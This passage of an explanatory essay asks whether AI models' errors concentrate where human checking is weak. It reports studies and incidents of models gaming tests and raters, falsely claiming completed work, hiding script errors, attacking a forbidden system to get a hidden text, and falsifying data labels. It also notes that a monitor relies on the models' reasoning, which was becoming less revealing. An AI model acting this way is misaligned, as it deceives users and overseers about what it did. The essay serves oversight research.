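It is much less clear that ordinary training on approval would change answers in the same way. When a model can't find the correct answer and its reward model couldn't recognise it, more persuasive arguments are almost the only way to get a higher reward. With the full story, a model can also get a higher reward by being right, and the critics' rerun suggests that it may learn to. The 24-point rises in reading could therefore be close to the most that such training can produce, or at least far above what happens when the model can find correct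 answers.

The programming result is a better guide to ordinary training. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the model could solve about 35% of the problems at the start, so it could often have written a correct program. The raters' false approvals still rose by 18 points. But a reward for passing two easy tests is the same for a correct program as for one that fails every other test, and developers who have a full set of tests would normally use more of them. The result is most relevant to problems where only a few simple checks are available, and it is based on the judgments of ten students.

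The experiment also leaves open whether training makes errors cluster where checking is weak. Wen and colleagues report average false approval rates, and an average could rise because the rate rose equally on every item or mostly on items that were already hard to check. Telling these apart would require a separate measure of how hard each item is to check. The verdicts on the earlier version's answers can't provide it, because an item would look hard to check if one rater happened to miss an error on it, and the next verdict on that item would tend to be better by chance.

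### Has anyone repeated it?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the human study with repaired training. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a later study with people, varied the explanation that accompanied an answer instead of the model's training. Participants accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Wrong answers made up an especially large share of those accepted when the explanation only argued for the answer, and the smallest share when it gave points for and against. One-sided arguments can therefore mislead people without any new training on approval. This makes it more plausible that the reading models of Wen and colleagues gained approval by arguing better, but the study didn't test whether ordinary training would teach a model to do that.

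The closest repeats of the main experiment use AI raters and complete problems. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on school mathematics problems, rewarding solutions that the same model accepted as correct. On 1,319 test problems, the share of accepted answers rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The false approval rate rose from 65% to 91%. The problems didn't change and the number of wrong answers hardly changed, so harder problems can't explain much of this rise. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy stayed about the same.

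Zhou also found that the errors weren't especially subtle. When the judge was told to recompute the solution, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's, it accepted only about 1%. The training had apparently exploited the judge's tendency to go along with an answer it was shown. A rater who works out the answer first might also resist such errors, though people with three minutes and a long passage may not have time to do so.

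But this experiment has the same limitation as the reading task. Zhou had the model answer in a format that left no room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low on problems it could often have solved. In a separate test where the model could reason, accuracy was 84% before training, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was 9 points instead of 74. Part of that difference arises because the gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. The judge still accepted 54% of the remaining errors.

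Wang let the models write out their reasoning, and false approvals still rose, but the strength of the judge made a large difference. Late in training, the strongest of the Qwen2.5 judges accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. Wen and colleagues might likewise have found a smaller effect if their raters had had more time or better tools, but no one has tried this with people.

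For programming, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares training on a benchmark's original tests with training on a stricter set. The share of wrong programs that the original tests accepted reached its long-run level within the first few training steps. The same wrong outputs appeared before training, which suggests that the model was selecting from mistakes it already made rather than inventing new ones to fit the tests. An audit of 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones found that only about half were actually wrong. This result is milder than the 18-point rise among human raters, perhaps because a benchmark's ordinary tests leave fewer gaps than the two easiest tests.

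## What do reports from everyday use of AI agents show?

The experiments described so far used questions and short programs. AI agents, models that plan and carry out work over many steps, now take on jobs such as building software or running a research project. The person who assigned the job may read only the final summary. According to two arguments published in 2026, such agents tend to fail where people have trouble noticing, but neither argument includes a comparison of tasks of equal difficulty.

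### Failures in large, open-ended work

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, focus on agents that do AI safety research. They argue that optimizing these agents against raters will leave mostly errors that reviewers miss, because much of this research has no clear test of success and people judge it unreliably.

They cite convincing but false proofs, overselling of unfinished work and cheating on tests as examples from current models, and note that such behaviour seems to get worse on harder tasks. Shared difficulty also predicts this trend. They think many of these errors are fairly easy to catch at present, so the examples aren't yet a cluster of missed errors.

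Some of their other reasons for expecting missed errors would apply even if agents had never been trained on raters' approval. Agents may make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human would make them. Agents also produce more research than people have time to review carefully.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports that the Anthropic models he mainly worked with, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often left parts of a job undone, claimed to have finished and played down problems. This happened mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, that differed from ordinary software work, or that a program couldn't easily check. The parts the models skipped were typically the harder ones.

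In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handles several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described the old versions as a way to keep the program compatible with other code.

Greenblatt blames the way developers graded hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning, tentatively guessing that models earned more reward by skipping part of a task without saying so than by trying it and visibly failing.

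### Hard tasks were also hard to check

A small repair to a program with good tests is easier both to do and to check than an open-ended research project. If agents fail more often on research projects, either difference could be the reason.

The amount of work matters too. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. Opus 4.6 has a window five times as large and left far fewer tasks badly incomplete, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to the larger window. Training may have taught the models to stop early by penalising long attempts or cutting them off. That would be a fault in the rewards, but it wouldn't involve raters missing errors.

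Good tests can also help an agent correct errors before it delivers its work. Suppose an agent's first attempt is wrong on 30% of tasks, whether or not they come with tests. If the tests let it find and fix two-thirds of those errors, it will deliver wrong work on 10% of the tasks with tests and 30% of the others. This 20-percentage-point gap comes from the agent checking its work, not from anything it learned about its raters.

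Comparisons between models are also hard to interpret when the tasks change. Greenblatt saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but had also begun to use agents more often on tasks that seem to encourage cheating. Greenblatt says this may explain much of the difference.

One bias works in the opposite direction, because users can report only the failures they discover, and they discover fewer on tasks that are hard to check. Errors could therefore be more concentrated on those tasks than they appear.

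### Could these be innocent mistakes?

An agent that can't see the gap in its own proof will present the proof as complete. If the reader can't see the gap either, the agent seems to be exploiting a weak reviewer, even though it has done its best. On this view, agents need to become more capable, and until they do, their missed errors will occur mostly on hard problems.

Greenblatt concedes that this may be right in many cases, writing that "it's not totally clear the extent to which it's an alignment problem" rather than a capability problem. Some of the failures could each be "an innocent mistake solved by further generic capabilities".

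Other details fit this reply less well. When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. Another agent ran a script to set up new computers. The script printed errors, but the agent reported that the task was done and mentioned the failure only when Greenblatt asked. Reading an error message is easy, so difficulty is a poor explanation for leaving the errors out of the report.

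However, an agent's admitting a problem when questioned doesn't prove that it had seen the problem earlier. The question may prompt a new check. It may also suggest to the agent that a problem exists. When Greenblatt asked one agent to look for issues, it kept asking where the issue was, although there wasn't one. The script is a stronger case because the error messages were in the agent's record before it wrote its report.

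### Tasks with no honest solution

Developers also test models on coding tasks that nobody can solve honestly. Every model fails these tasks, so differences in what models do next can't come from differences in how many they solve. Anthropic counts how often a model tries to cheat the tests, with and without an instruction not to. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the results from Anthropic's safety report on that model:

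| Model | Cheating without the instruction | Cheating with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

The instruction cut Opus 4.7's cheating by almost three-quarters, so most of that cheating wasn't an unavoidable result of failing. Some of it may have been a misunderstanding, since a model could take passing the tests to be the whole aim. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each came from 40 attempts. If so, the differences in the middle column could easily be chance, but chance would hardly explain Opus 4.7's fall from 18 attempts to 5.

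On impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, an instruction reduced cheating by Mythos Preview from 13.3% to 3.8%, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of that model's safety report. But Opus 4.6 cheated more with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

False claims of success are harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. The task was equally impossible for all three, so its difficulty can't explain the rise. However, Apollo saw no deception by GPT-5.5 in its other tests of this kind.

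OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer test that used nearly impossible problems. Researchers chose the hardest problems from a benchmark in which a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They put a second copy of the text in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked the forbidden system in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time. So a model can fail at a task without cheating. But in its written reasoning, Astra often considered whether the task was impossible on purpose, and it might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

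These results show that difficulty alone doesn't determine whether a model cheats or makes false claims. They don't show that human approval taught the model to do so, because it could also learn to fake success from incomplete automatic tests. They also don't show that false claims are more common where checking is weak. A researcher could test that by giving models the same impossible task twice, once with a user who promises to run every test and once with a user who plans to read only the summary. A model that has learned to exploit weak checks should claim success more often with the second user, while a model that is honestly confused should claim it about equally often with both.

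### Systematic and random errors

If training has taught a model particular errors that win approval, those errors should recur when it attempts the same task again. A model that is simply out of its depth may go wrong in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are by splitting them into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

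Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance.

The tests covered exam questions, software repairs and safety questions, and used 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The share of a model's error that came from variance grew as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks, but not on hard ones.

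This suggests that much of the failure on long, hard tasks is erratic, which fits difficulty better than optimization against raters. But bias can grow even as variance makes up a larger share of the error. If squared bias rises from 6 units on easy tasks to 12 on hard ones, and variance rises from 4 to 28, the share of variance rises from 40% to 70% while the systematic part doubles. Hägele and colleagues place reward hacking (earning reward without doing what the developer wanted) in the systematic part, and think it deserves relatively more attention.

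Measuring bias and variance also requires a known correct answer. Developers can reward correctness directly on tasks that have one, so the experiments provide little evidence about open-ended work, where optimization against raters is the greater worry.

The split between systematic and varied errors doesn't match the two explanations exactly either. Difficulty can cause systematic errors, as when a model always chooses a simple method that is too slow for large inputs. Varied answers can also be systematically convincing, as when a model defends 6 in one run and 14 in another using the same confident style, and raters accept both. It would therefore help to run each task several times and record both how much the answers differ and how consistently raters accept the wrong ones.

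The same reasoning applies to what agents report about their work. Greenblatt almost never saw an agent say that it might have done a bad job. If agents' reports were wrong at random, some would make the work sound worse than it was. But an honest agent will also sound too positive whenever it overlooks its own mistakes. To tell whether an agent overlooked a mistake or knowingly left it out, someone has to compare the report with what the agent had seen.

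### Wrong work and false reports

An agent's work is wrong if it doesn't meet the requirements of the task. Its report is false if it contradicts what the agent did or saw. Either can happen without the other:

| | Accurate report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work | The program works, and the agent ran the tests it lists | The program works, but the agent never ran the tests it lists |
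| Wrong work | The program has a bug, and the agent accurately lists the few tests it passed | The program failed a test, and the agent reports that all tests passed |

Difficulty easily explains a bug in a program, but it is a much weaker explanation for an agent's claim to have run a test that it didn't run. It may still explain some false claims. On a very long task, the record of an early failure may no longer fit in the context window. An agent may also repeat a false claim from another agent's summary, which Greenblatt suspects happened on some very hard tasks.

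Even so, agents have more failures to misreport on hard tasks. If an agent fails 10% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and reports 30% of its failures as successes in both groups, it will falsely claim success on 3% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hard ones. Difficulty accounts for the whole increase, so, as with missed errors, a study should report the share of failures that the agent misreports as well as the total number of false claims.

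This also affects comparisons between old and new models. A newer model solves more of the same tasks, so it has fewer failures to hide. Greenblatt therefore argues that testing every model on a fixed set of tasks can make progress look better than it is. Impossible tasks avoid this problem because no model can solve them.

Some comparisons between newer models nearly hold capability fixed. OpenAI measured false statements about completed actions, checks and available tools on coding tasks chosen to provoke them. With both models set to reason as much as possible, GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly eight times as many such statements as its successor, GPT-6 Sol. The successor wasn't clearly more capable, since it did about as well in cybersecurity tests and slightly worse at finding bugs in research experiments. A change in training is therefore a more likely explanation for the difference than greater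 capability. But this shows only that training can reduce false reports, not that rewarding approval caused them.

In another test for the same report, Apollo had models label data in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, so task difficulty probably didn't cause its few false labels. Apollo cautions that Astra often mentioned being tested, which makes its low rates weak evidence about real use.

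Anthropic's results also point to rapid change. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 summarized its coding work dishonestly 4.6% of the time, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 scored only 29.3% on a set of very hard programming tasks. The two figures come from different tests, but they suggest that a model can report its work fairly honestly long before it can do most of the hardest work.

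### What a developer could measure in real use

Developers already have much of the data they would need. To compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use of agents. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had both models continue from there, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 13.6% of Astra's and 19.5% of Sol's for milder problems, including overstated success.

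Rates of serious flags can differ widely between sets of tasks. In the comparison with Astra, serious flags for Sol amount to 0.135% of tasks. An earlier safety report gave 0.251% for the same model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The tasks may have been different, and OpenAI had also changed its categories of misbehaviour.

The monitor partly relies on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Some of the decline in flags could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. OpenAI also didn't compare well-checked tasks with badly checked ones, so the results can't show whether problems are more common in one group than the other.

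A developer could make that comparison with a random sample of finished tasks, since a sample of complaints would leave out the errors that users missed. The developer would score each task's difficulty with a reference model and measure how well ordinary reviewers can check it, then match each task that reviewers check badly with one of similar difficulty that they check well. Experts with plenty of time would later review the agent's work on both, without knowing whether the user had accepted it. This would show how often the work was wrong and how often users had accepted wrong work.

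The experts should first judge the work without the agent's summary. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers often believed misleading summaries, so runs in which an agent cheated could look better despite achieving less. A second group could review the same work with the summary, which would show how much the summary misleads people. The developer could separately check the agent's report against the log of its actions. This is often easy even when the work is hard to judge, because the developer can see in the log whether a test ran and whether it passed.

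Such a study would be expensive but feasible. It would need about 900 tasks of each kind to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 15% and 20%. At an hour per review, that is 1,800 hours of expert time.

Greenblatt made a forecast that this kind of data could test. He gives a 70% chance that the problems will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks that are as hard to check as the original ones, and as hard for new models as those were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thinks similar problems are very likely to persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree. If they persist on those tasks but disappear from equally difficult tasks that are easy to check, difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

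Even matched tasks would not show whether errors come from exploitation or from weaker training where feedback is poor. To separate the two, a developer could use tasks that specialists can check well and non-specialists can't, which Bowkis and colleagues propose for testing oversight methods. The developer would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one on specialists' approval and one on non-specialists'. The tasks would be equally hard for both copies, and only the quality of the checking would differ. Weak feedback could explain why the copy trained on non-specialists' approval kept more of its old errors, but not why it made more errors that non-specialists accept than it did before training.
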